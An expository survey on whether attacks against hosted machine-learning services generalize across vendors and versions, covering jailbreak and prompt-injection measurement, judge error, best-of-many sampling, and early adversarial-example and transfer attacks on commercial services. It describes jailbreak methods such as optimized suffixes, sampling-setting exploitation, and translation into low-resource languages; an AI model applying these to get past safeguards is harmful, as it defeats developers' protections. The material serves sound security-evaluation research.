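# Do security findings about one machine-learning service hold for others? External validity across vendors, model types and configurations

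## Hosted services and what it means for a security finding to generalize

A hosted machine-learning service is a model and its surrounding software, which customers use over a network and do not run themselves. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and many smaller companies sell such services for tasks ranging from labelling photographs to writing software. Security researchers attack these services to find out how they fail, and often publish the share of attempts that succeeded. Suppose a team alters 100 photographs too slightly for people to notice, submits them to vendor A's image-labelling service, and gets wrong labels for 70. What can a customer of vendor B, which sells a competing service for the same task, conclude about B's service from this result?

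How much the customer can conclude about B from the experiment on A depends on what the two services have in common and on which claim about B the customer wants to make. The vendors' use of similar technology does not guarantee that B has the same weakness, but an experiment on A alone can still provide evidence about B.

### The layers of a service

Between a customer's request and the answer lie several layers, and an attack can succeed or fail at any of them.

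| Layer | What it does | How it can change the result of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Input processing | Resizes an image, or places standing instructions (a system prompt) ahead of the user's text | Resizing can erase a small alteration that the attacker made to an image |
| Model | Turns the processed input into a prediction or a text | Models trained on different data make different mistakes |
| Output format | Returns a bare label, a label with confidence scores, or free text | Scores give an attacker more information per query than a bare label |
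| Filters | Block or rewrite certain inputs and outputs | From outside, a filtered weak model can look like a robust one |
| Access rules | Set prices, query limits and conditions for opening an account | A tight query limit rules out attacks that need millions of queries |
| Version | Determines which model and settings stand behind the product name on a given day | An attack that worked in March may fail in June |

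A service's configuration is all the settings around the model that can change its output, including the system prompt, the filters, the output format, the tools the model can use and the numerical precision at which it runs. A snapshot is one dated, fixed version of a model, and a single product name may cover several snapshots.

Outsiders see little of how a hosted service is set up. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that developers routinely keep even the parameter counts of proprietary models secret. A researcher who receives a refusal often cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a filter.

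Vendors and versions differ enough that a security finding about one service may not hold for another, or for a later version of the same one. *HAPI* (2022) collected 1,761,417 predictions from commercial services of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others between 2020 and 2022. Services for the same task performed very differently, and the accuracy of several fell on particular test sets during those years. *HAPI* measured ordinary accuracy, not attacks, but a service that now answers ordinary inputs differently may well answer an attacker's inputs differently too. Product names are a poor guide to whether a model has changed, because a vendor can rename a product without changing its model or change the model without renaming the product. In May 2026, for instance, Google Cloud was folding its Vertex AI platform into a product called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

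The platform beneath all these layers consists of the servers, storage and account systems on which the service runs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the platform to ordinary cybersecurity. The separation makes sense because a vendor can defend well against one kind of attack and badly against the other. *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) catalogues the guarantees of seven large cloud providers and lists encryption of customers' models, in storage and in transit, for all seven. Encryption keeps a thief from reading the files, but a model can still leak information about its training data through its answers.

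### Three kinds of service

In a custom-training service, the customer supplies data and the vendor's software builds a model from it. Google Cloud's *Train and use your own models* describes one such product, AutoML, which automates data preparation, model selection, tuning and deployment for images and tables. Two customers of the same vendor therefore get different models, though the same procedure built both. An attack that works on one customer's model may not work on another's, so generalization is a question even within a single vendor.

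The vendor of a ready-made prediction service trains a model once, for a task such as image tagging or speech recognition, and sells its predictions to all customers. A weakness that one customer finds will therefore usually affect the others too, unless the vendor has since replaced the model.

Language-model services return free text, and some also take actions. An agent here is a program built on a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to pursue a goal someone has given it. Customers typically write their own system prompts and connect their own documents and tools, so two customers using the same endpoint (one network address at which one provider serves one model) may run systems with very different weaknesses. Several companies may also host the same model, so a model's name no longer identifies the vendor.

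### The attacks

Researchers test these services mainly against six families of attack. The definitions follow Vassilev and colleagues, except for model extraction, which they define more broadly as any attack that extracts details of a model's architecture or parameters.

- An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has modified so that a trained model misclassifies it or otherwise misbehaves.
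- Model extraction is the building of a copy of a hosted model from its answers to queries.
- Membership inference is an attack that determines whether a particular record was part of a model's training data.
- Data poisoning is an attack in which the adversary controls part of the data from which a model learns.
- A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user tries to get around the restrictions that a developer has placed on a model's outputs.
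- Prompt injection is an attack that exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to instructions from a more trusted party, for example when a model reads a web page that contains hidden commands.

Some attacks apply only to certain kinds of service. Poisoning is a concern for customers who upload training data collected from the internet, but customers of a ready-made prediction service have no training data to protect. Prompt injection requires a model that takes instructions in text.

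Researchers must also state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or no knowledge and works through the same interface as ordinary users. Attackers of a hosted service usually start with only black-box access. A white-box laboratory experiment can show the worst case, but its success rate applies to an attacker with full knowledge of the system, whom most vendors will never face.

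### Internal, external and measurement validity

Whether an experiment supports a conclusion is an old problem in medicine and the social sciences, and the vocabulary for it comes from there.

Internal validity concerns cause and effect inside the experiment. In the example above, vendor A's service gave wrong labels for 70 altered photographs. If it also mislabels 10 of the same photographs before anyone alters them, then the alteration accounts for a rise of 60 and not for all 70. König and colleagues write the effect of a change as a difference between two expected outcomes:

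τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

In their work, ψ is a developer's recipe for training a model, a is a change to that recipe, ∅ means no change, and y is the outcome. The same notation can describe an attack. Let ψ be vendor A's service in one configuration, let a be the alteration of the photographs, and let y be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The effect is then 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

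External validity concerns how far that effect holds elsewhere. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002), the standard textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, defines it as whether a causal relationship holds over "variations in experimental units, settings, treatment variables and measurement variables" (quoted in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*, 2023). In the notation above, vendor B's customer wants to know the gap between τ for service ψ and τ for another service ψ′. A finding must be internally valid before it can generalize. If a fault in the team's upload script caused the 70 wrong labels, the team has not found an effect that could hold for vendor B.

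Measurement validity concerns whether a number measures what researchers say it measures. König and colleagues, who use the older term construct validity, give an example from privacy research. Researchers often want to know how easily an attacker can recover data from a model's pre-training, the long first phase in which the model typically sees each example once. Repeating that phase would be too expensive, so they train a finished model further on private data in several passes and attack the result. Models memorize repeated examples much better than examples they saw once and early, so the experiment tends to overstate the leakage even when it is carried out correctly. This is a problem of measurement validity because the team has measured leakage from the extra training instead of from pre-training. König and colleagues treat it differently from an experiment on a small model that stands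 in for a large one, which threatens external validity because the effect is real but may not hold at scale.

### Generalizing and transporting

Statisticians distinguish two ways of extending a result. In *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, Degtiar and Rose (2021) call this generalizing when the study population is part of the population of interest, and transporting when the population of interest lies at least partly outside the study population. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* (2022) defines transporting more strictly, as extending a result between populations that do not overlap at all. Researchers who test A's service on 100 photographs and extend their conclusion to all photographs of the same sort are generalizing. If they extend it to B, they are transporting it under either definition, because they sent nothing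 to B.

Generalizing is the easier of the two, but it still takes care. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the listed questions are only a sample of that population. The inputs used to test an attack are also only a sample.

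Researchers can sometimes correct for a selection of pictures that does not match a customer's. Suppose that the 100 photographs consisted of 80 portraits and 20 landscapes, and that A mislabelled 68 of the portraits (85%) and 2 of the landscapes (10%). A customer of A whose pictures are 20% portraits and 80% landscapes should expect 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25% wrong labels under the same attack, compared with 70% in the experiment. The calculation works if the attack succeeds as often on the customer's pictures as on pictures of the same type in the experiment, and if the experiment included every type that the customer has. Degtiar and Rose set out general forms of both conditions and add that the treatment must be the same in both places.

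For the customer of B, the same arithmetic helps only if B also mislabels 85% of altered portraits and 10% of altered landscapes, and no amount of data from A can establish that. Degtiar and Rose give a similar example, in which researchers applying a result from teaching hospitals to community clinics cannot adjust for the type of hospital because it is what separates the two groups. The same problem arises here because the vendor separates A's data from B's. Ten thousand more queries to A would make the estimate for A very precise, but the sample would still contain only one vendor.

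Degtiar and Rose list four sources of bias when a result is applied to a new population: differences in the subjects, the setting, the treatment and the outcomes. Most of the available statistical methods deal with the subjects and assume that the other three stay the same. This also limits their use here, because a move from A to B changes the setting, every layer in the table above, and often the details of the attack. König and colleagues similarly conclude that experiments on small models standing in for large ones are not enough to show that the results hold at scale, and that researchers must also run experiments on larger models.

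### Four findings that may or may not carry over

So far, "the finding" has referred to several different claims. A study of vendor A can support claims about whether a weakness exists, how large it is, how services rank, or what causes the weakness. These claims need different evidence, and some generalize better than others.

The existence of a weakness is the easiest finding to establish, because one genuine success against A is enough. That success gives B's customer good reason to test B rather than assume it is safe. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often has, and that defences are mostly empirical. It would therefore be surprising if a broad type of weakness affected only one vendor. Researchers can also send B the photographs they altered for A. When an attack prepared on one model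 succeeds on another, this is called transfer, and it shows that B has a weakness of its own. Failure shows much less, because an attacker who prepares photographs specifically for B may still succeed.

The size of an effect generalizes far less reliably. Researchers usually report it as an attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a judge (a person, rule or model) counts as achieved. The rate depends on the inputs, the number of attempts, the configuration and the strictness of the judge, and two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same underlying quantity. Common procedures might help, but NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for valid AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The customer of B should not expect 70%, or any other particular rate, because of the experiment on A.

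A ranking of services can hold even when their measured error rates do not. If service A mislabels 70 altered photographs and service B mislabels 50, and a harder set of photographs adds 10 errors to each, both error rates change but A is still the weaker service. The ranking can reverse when a change affects the vendors unequally, for example when B's advantage came from a filter that recognizes only one type of alteration. Small test sets also make rankings less reliable. In NIST's analysis, some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a higher benchmark score was weak evidence that a model would do better on similar questions. Rankings can become outdated too, because a vendor can replace its model without announcing it and overtake or fall behind a competitor.

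The cause of a difference between services is the hardest thing to establish from outside. Suppose that services A and B use different types of model and A does worse. The type of model may be responsible, but so may the training data, the image resizing or a filter, since the services differ in all of these. König and colleagues describe the same problem in research on training costs. Newer families of models need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score, which may be due to their architecture, but over the same years developers have also changed their training data to resemble the benchmarks more closely. To separate such explanations, researchers have to change one layer and hold the others fixed, which vendors of live services rarely allow. Researchers can do this with their own models, but the result may not hold for a commercial service.

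When researchers can establish a cause, it is more useful to B's customer than any rate, because it gives the customer something to check. If an attacker could copy A's model cheaply because A returned detailed confidence scores, the customer can check whether B's answers include them too. If the cause was how A's vendor trained its model, B's answers will not show whether B's vendor did the same, so the customer has to ask the vendor or test the service.

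## When two attack success rates can be compared

A customer choosing between two vendors may find published attack success rates of, say, 65% for one service and 40% for the other. The service with the higher rate is not necessarily weaker, because the two research teams may have measured different quantities, or the same quantity with different errors. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains when such a comparison is justified. It draws on measurement theory, which social scientists use for quantities that cannot be observed directly, such as the health of an economy.

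They compare the problem to a clinical trial. If doctors reported two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the old one, readers would reject the comparison however many patients took part, because the two percentages measure different things. Attack success rates often measure different things too, but the difference is harder to spot because researchers use the same name for all of them.

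### What a success rate estimates

The paper's main example is the jailbreak. A target system L in configuration φ receives a harmful request and returns a response. A judge J labels the response 1 if it counts as a success for the attacker and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is the average of these labels over the team's list of requests.

The team usually wants to draw a conclusion about more than its own list. To say what that conclusion is about, it has to specify a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

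- The goal distribution D is the population of harmful requests that the list is supposed to represent.
- The success criterion s defines which responses are truly undesirable. The judge is only a practical substitute for it, and often a poor one.
- The conditions C cover what the attacker knows and can do, including the number of attempts.

Let P be a request drawn from D, and P′ the same request after the attacker has altered it. For an attacker with a single attempt, the true quantity is

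α = Pr[s(L(P′; φ); P) = 1]

Statisticians call a true quantity of this kind an estimand. The measured rate is an estimate of it.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the two estimands would support the claim the researchers want to make. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. A confidence interval addresses neither condition, since it covers only the chance variation from testing a limited number of requests.

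Using the same procedure on both systems does not guarantee that the conditions are met. If one vendor has trained its model on the test requests, the test no longer measures the same thing for both. The conditions can also be met with different procedures. For example, a team studying toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxic speech but has to test for it differently in English and in French.

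Whether two attack success rates can be compared depends on the claim, particularly on what the team counts as the system. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received perfect safety scores because moderation software at the vendors' interfaces blocked every request before it reached the model. Those scores are relevant to a customer who buys access through the same interfaces, but they are not evidence of how either model would respond without the moderation. They therefore cannot support a claim that one model is safer than another.

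### One attempt or the best of 392

An attack success rate is usually the share of goals the attacker achieves, not the share of attempts that succeed. If the attacker may try several times, researchers typically count a goal as achieved when any attempt succeeds. A team can therefore raise the rate just by allowing more attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a language model from Meta. One attack, GCG, uses optimization to find a string of characters to add to the request. The other, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's text-generation settings. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

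The two success rates are based on very different numbers of responses per request. For GCG, the team ran 500 optimization steps on each request and then judged a single response. For Generation Exploitation, it collected 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. GCG's 31% therefore estimates how often one response succeeds, while Generation Exploitation's 89% is close to an estimate of how often at least one of 392 does.

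The size of the advantage follows from a short calculation. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and so

Pr(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 0.01 and K = 392, this gives 1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98. An attacker with 392 tries will therefore almost certainly succeed on a request where the model fails once in a hundred tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have given GCG 392 chances too, by judging responses to 392 of the 500 strings it produced along the way.

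The same arithmetic can make identical services look different. Suppose 2% of attack attempts succeed against both vendor A and vendor B, whatever the request. A team that tries each request once against A will measure a success rate of about 2%, while a team that tries each request 50 times against B and counts it as a success if any attempt works will measure about 64%.

#### The replication on Llama 2

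Huang and colleagues had also claimed that some generation settings make a model more vulnerable. To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They used the same 100 harmful requests and 49 settings, but drew 49 responses for every combination of request and setting, or 240,100 per model. They also tried two temperatures higher than those in the original study. Temperature controls how much randomness there is in the choice of each word.

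On the 13B model, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The rate for the best of 49 attempts, however, rose as the settings became more random, because more requests had some chance of success. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but others that had almost never succeeded now did so occasionally, so the average hardly moved.

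Two models can have the same success rate for one attempt but very different rates for the best of 49. Suppose that one model always complies with 2 requests out of 10 and never with the other 8. Its success rate is 20% for one attempt and still 20% for the best of 49. Suppose that another model complies with each of the 10 requests one time in five. Its rate is also 20% for one attempt, but almost 100% for the best of 49. Putting an average success rate into the formula for repeated attempts can therefore give the wrong answer. Researchers need the probability for each request.

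Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the gain in attack success came from combining random settings with many attempts, rather than from the settings alone. Their evidence is strongest on the 13B model. On the 7B model, the success rate for a single attempt rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings seem to have had some effect of their own.

#### Asking again as a baseline

If repetition alone can produce high success rates, an elaborate attack should at least do better than repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries per request but sent the plain requests only once as a baseline. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 31% of the plain requests succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most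 of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but repeating the plain requests removed most of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage.

A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running language models. When they sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B once each, none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times, a language-model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests. One of the researchers read the responses and, without formal criteria, put the figure at about 42%.

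The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Vicuna, another small language model. One was based on fictional scenarios and the other on rewriting the request. They first allowed the fictional-scenario method one response per request and the rewriting method up to 25. The rewriting method had the higher success rate, 64% compared with 32%. When both were allowed at most five responses, the fictional-scenario method had the higher rate, 66% compared with 16%. The second test also reduced the rewriting method's separate starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The team did not repeat the complete experiment to see how much the results vary by chance.

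Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by publishing more than one number. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate as a function of the number of attempts, which would let readers compare two services at any number of attempts that both studies cover. For attacks with many adjustable settings, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring the gap between the best success rate and the average over all settings, as well as the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting.

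### How the judge's errors change the rate

Even if two studies allow the same number of attempts, the judge can distort the comparison. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures it counts as successes.

Suppose that a share α of all responses are real successes. The judge counts TPR × α of the responses correctly as successes. The remaining share, 1 − α, are failures, and the judge adds FPR × (1 − α) by mistake. The expected attack success rate for a single attempt is the sum:

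E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The error rates in the table are the only ones that fit the figures in their example.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
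| True positive rate of the judge | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate of the judge | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of the judge | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected attack success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B's measured attack success rate is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60, and system A's is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. System B appears to be 14 percentage points worse, entirely because of the judge. A larger test would not help, since it would only estimate 0.46 and 0.60 more precisely. Reporting that the judge is equally accurate on both systems is not enough either.

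A judge's errors tend to make very safe services look worse than they are and very weak ones look better. With the judge's error rates for system B, a system that resisted every attack would still show a 30% attack success rate, and one that resisted none would show only 90%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this pattern for imperfect judges in general.

#### Correcting for the judge

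Researchers who know the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (E(ASR) − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50, and for system A (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50, so the false difference disappears. The error rates have to come from responses that people have labelled. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to run the judge on a small labelled sample and count how often it agrees with the label among the real successes and how often it disagrees among the real failures. Researchers comparing vendors need a labelled sample from each one, because the error rates may differ between them.

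A simpler correction multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends it for a classifier that flags too many responses, where it lowered the rate by about 16%. The paper warns that it does not help with language-model judges that mainly err by missing real successes. In the example above, precision is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 for system B and 0.38/0.46 ≈ 0.83 for system A, so the corrected rates are 0.45 and 0.38. The correction removes the false positives but does not restore the missed successes, so two equally vulnerable systems still appear to differ by 7 points.

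#### How large the errors are in practice

Published results suggest that judges treat systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for harmful output, but rarely made such mistakes on other models. In the same work, a judge based on fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, so a customer choosing between the two models would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two judges.

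*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, one widely used judge correctly classified 45% of the responses that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. These figures probably understate how accurate judges are in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The difference between the two models is still a reason not to assume that a judge has the same error rate for all vendors.

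The judge's instructions also affect the measured rate. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public test set. Zhang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same responses under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. GLM-5 had a higher share than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower share under another (15.0% against 16.8%). DeepSeek V3 had the highest share under all 12, which suggests that large differences between models can persist when the judge's instructions change, even if small ones do not. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which instructions were best.

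Judges also make different mistakes on different attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the goals as achieved, while a language model with detailed scoring instructions counted 2.7%. In a sample of 50 responses from Vicuna, 31 contained no refusal but only translated the request back into English, which is of no use to an attacker.

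#### Judge errors over many attempts

The formula for E(ASR) covers a single attempt. With repeated attempts, the judge has more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would report success on about 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts each, even if no response was harmful. After 392 attempts, it would report success on 98%. A service that really does fail on 1% of attempts would produce the same figure, so the success rate alone can't distinguish it from a perfectly safe one.

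This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, but a judge that misreads one harmless response may well misread similar ones. The problem still occurs in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined an attack called Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly different attempts per request. In one comparison, correcting for the judge's precision moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate of all the attacks to the lowest.

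### How the choice of requests changes a ranking

Measurement validity also requires that the listed requests belong to the population of interest. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories of forbidden use, and reported success rates above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against the policy OpenAI probably had in force at the time. They found that compliance would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven and would not break it in two. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence that a service is unsafe.

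Even if every request on the list is suitable and the judge makes no mistakes, the proportions of different kinds of request can determine which service looks safer. In an invented example, service A fails on 10% of requests in category 1 and 40% in category 2, and service B fails on 20% and 25%.

| Mix of requests (category 1 / category 2) | Service A | Service B | Safer service |
|---|---|---|---|
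| 80% / 20% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% | 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 25% = 21% | A |
| 20% / 80% | 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34% | 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 25% = 24% | B |

Only the mix of requests differs between the two rows. A does better whenever category 1 makes up more than 60% of the requests. A benchmark that reports only the total does not show this.

Differences between categories can be much larger than in this example. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, where a higher score means a safer model, many models scored below 0.10 on requests about automated decision-making, while nearly all scored above 0.75 on requests for non-consensual nudity. Real benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. *CAREBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 swap places between two child-safety tests, one made up mainly of openly harmful requests and the other designed to detect earlier and subtler signs of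 risk to a child. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a version of Llama-8B with extra training on mathematics problems that was safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another. These benchmarks differ in more than their mix of categories, so reweighting the categories might not be enough to make their rankings match.

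When the mix is the only difference, the remedy is the calculation that the portraits and landscapes illustrated earlier. In general form, for a system L and a new population of requests D′,

α(L; D′) = Σ_c w′_c · α_c(L)

Here α_c(L) is the success rate against L on requests in category c, w′_c is the share of category c in the new population, and the sum runs over all categories. The conditions from the photograph example still apply, and researchers also need a published rate for each category, all based on the same number of attempts. The weights should reflect the customer's intended use. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the shares in many test sets reflect fairly arbitrary decisions by their compilers.

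As with the photographs, reweighting one vendor's results cannot produce another vendor's. The rates α_c(L) describe one system in one configuration, and changing w′_c does not change them. In the invented example, someone who knew only A's rates could correctly predict a 34% failure rate for A in the 20/80 mix, but the same prediction for B would be 10 points too high.

### When the conditions do not hold

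Chouldechova and colleagues present their two conditions as jointly sufficient for a meaningful comparison, and some weaker conclusions are possible when the conditions are not fully met. Suppose that a judge has the same error rates on both systems. Subtracting one expected rate from the other gives

E(ASR_A) − E(ASR_B) = (TPR − FPR) · (α_A − α_B)

Both measured rates may be wrong, but as long as the judge is more likely to flag a real success than a failure, the weaker system still tends to have the higher measured rate. With a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to a measured difference of 6.

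Some conclusions are still possible when the numbers of attempts differ. If service A fails on 60% of requests after one attempt and service B fails on 30% of the same requests after 50, then B's failure rate after one attempt cannot be above 30%. Apart from sampling error and judge error, A must be weaker against an attacker with one attempt. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024) made an earlier version of the argument, holding that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. That is a sensible default, but it is stricter than the mathematics requires.

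The experiments apply less widely than the formulas. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Chouldechova and colleagues ran it on their own machines. Nguyen and colleagues also used small models that anyone can download. Their figures do not show how often a current hosted service would fail, and a hosted service can also change between two tests. Someone who runs a model at home can set the temperature to 2.0 and ask 392 times, but a vendor may fix the temperature or limit the number of queries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because sending them harmful material to judge often led to account suspensions. A success rate for the best of 392 attempts on a downloaded model may therefore not apply to a hosted service, where the vendor might stop the attacker much earlier.

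Showing that a weakness exists does not require a comparable rate, because one genuine success is enough, however many attempts it took. Many teams attack a system only to find such examples, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this work from most of their argument. Someone still has to read the response to confirm that it is genuine, because a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about four of 392 harmless responses.

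## The first attacks on live services, 2016 to 2017

In 2016 and 2017, three research teams published attacks on commercial services that trained models for their customers. Success was easier to judge than in the jailbreak tests, because a service that labels a handwritten 7 as a 1 is wrong. The experiments cannot show which vendors were more secure.

The teams tested Amazon Machine Learning, Google Prediction API, BigML and MetaMind. They trained models in their own accounts, mostly on public data, and attacked them through the ordinary prediction interface. They did not attack any real customer's model, but the vendors' software had built the models, and the teams could not see inside the ones they attacked.

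The success rates below are historical and should not be applied to any current product. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports that Google's Prediction API had by then become the Google Cloud Machine Learning Engine. It is unconfirmed whether the Amazon, BigML and MetaMind services still exist in the form that the teams tested.

### Transfer between types of model

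An attacker who cannot see inside a service can prepare adversarial examples on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls, and hope they transfer to the service. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) tested how well this works when the surrogate and the target are different types of model. The researchers trained five types on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, altered 10,000 test images to fool each model, and tested the altered images on the others.

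| Type of model | How it classifies an image | Wrong labels for the altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Passes the image through layers of simple computing units | 0.82% to 38.27%, the lowest overall |
| Nearest neighbor | Copies the label of the most similar training image | Comparatively few |
| Logistic regression | Computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and turns the sums into probabilities | Considerably more than for the two types above |
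| Support vector machine | Separates the digits with boundaries that leave the widest possible margin | 91.43% of the images prepared on logistic regression |
| Decision tree | Asks a series of yes-or-no questions about pixels | 47.20% to 89.29%, the highest overall |

The ranges are wide because the result depends on both the model used to prepare the images and the model attacked. The support vector machine mislabelled nine in ten images prepared on logistic regression, while the neural network mislabelled fewer than four in ten from any set. An ensemble in which all five models voted still mislabelled 44.14% of the images prepared on logistic regression.

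Part of the variation comes from the attack itself. The team adjusted the alterations to about the same size, 11.5% on their measure, but could not adjust their method for decision trees, which produced alterations of only about 1%. If images prepared on a decision tree rarely fooled other models, the smaller alterations may be the reason.

Transfer between models of the same type also varied. The team trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 images. More than 94% of the images prepared to fool one logistic regression model also fooled the others, but for neural networks the rate was as low as 49% for some pairs. If two customers use the same training procedure on different data, the share of attacks that work on both of their models may therefore depend on the type of model.

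### Adversarial examples on Amazon, Google and MetaMind

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow then uploaded the same digit data to Amazon and Google. The resulting models were about equally accurate, at 92.17% and 92%. To attack each model, the team had the service label 100 digit images, then generated variations and had those labelled too. They trained a surrogate model on the labels, used it to alter 10,000 test images, and counted how many the service mislabelled. Amazon also returned confidence values, but the team ignored them.

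They tried two types of surrogate and three query budgets. The 2,000-query version used a more efficient method of choosing which images to submit.

| Surrogate | Queries to train it | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Logistic regression | 2,000 | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
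| Neural network | 2,000 | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |

Papernot and colleagues concluded from the first row, which contains the best-known figures, that Google's model was "a little more robust". Both models already mislabelled about 8% of unaltered digits, so the attack raised the error rate by about 88 points on Amazon and 81 on Google. But Google's rate is lower in only four of the six rows. An attacker who could choose the best of the six surrogates would reach 96.78% on Amazon and 97.72% on Google, which reverses the ranking. The team also attacked only one ordinarily trained model per vendor, so the table does not show how much the rates would vary if a service retrained its model.

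In a companion paper, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) reported an attack on MetaMind, a service that trained neural networks. MetaMind's model mislabelled 84.24% of the altered digits when the surrogate's training began with 150 MNIST images, and 78.72% when it began with 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. These rates are lower than most of those for Amazon and Google, but the starting images differed, so the gap is weak evidence that MetaMind's model was harder to fool.

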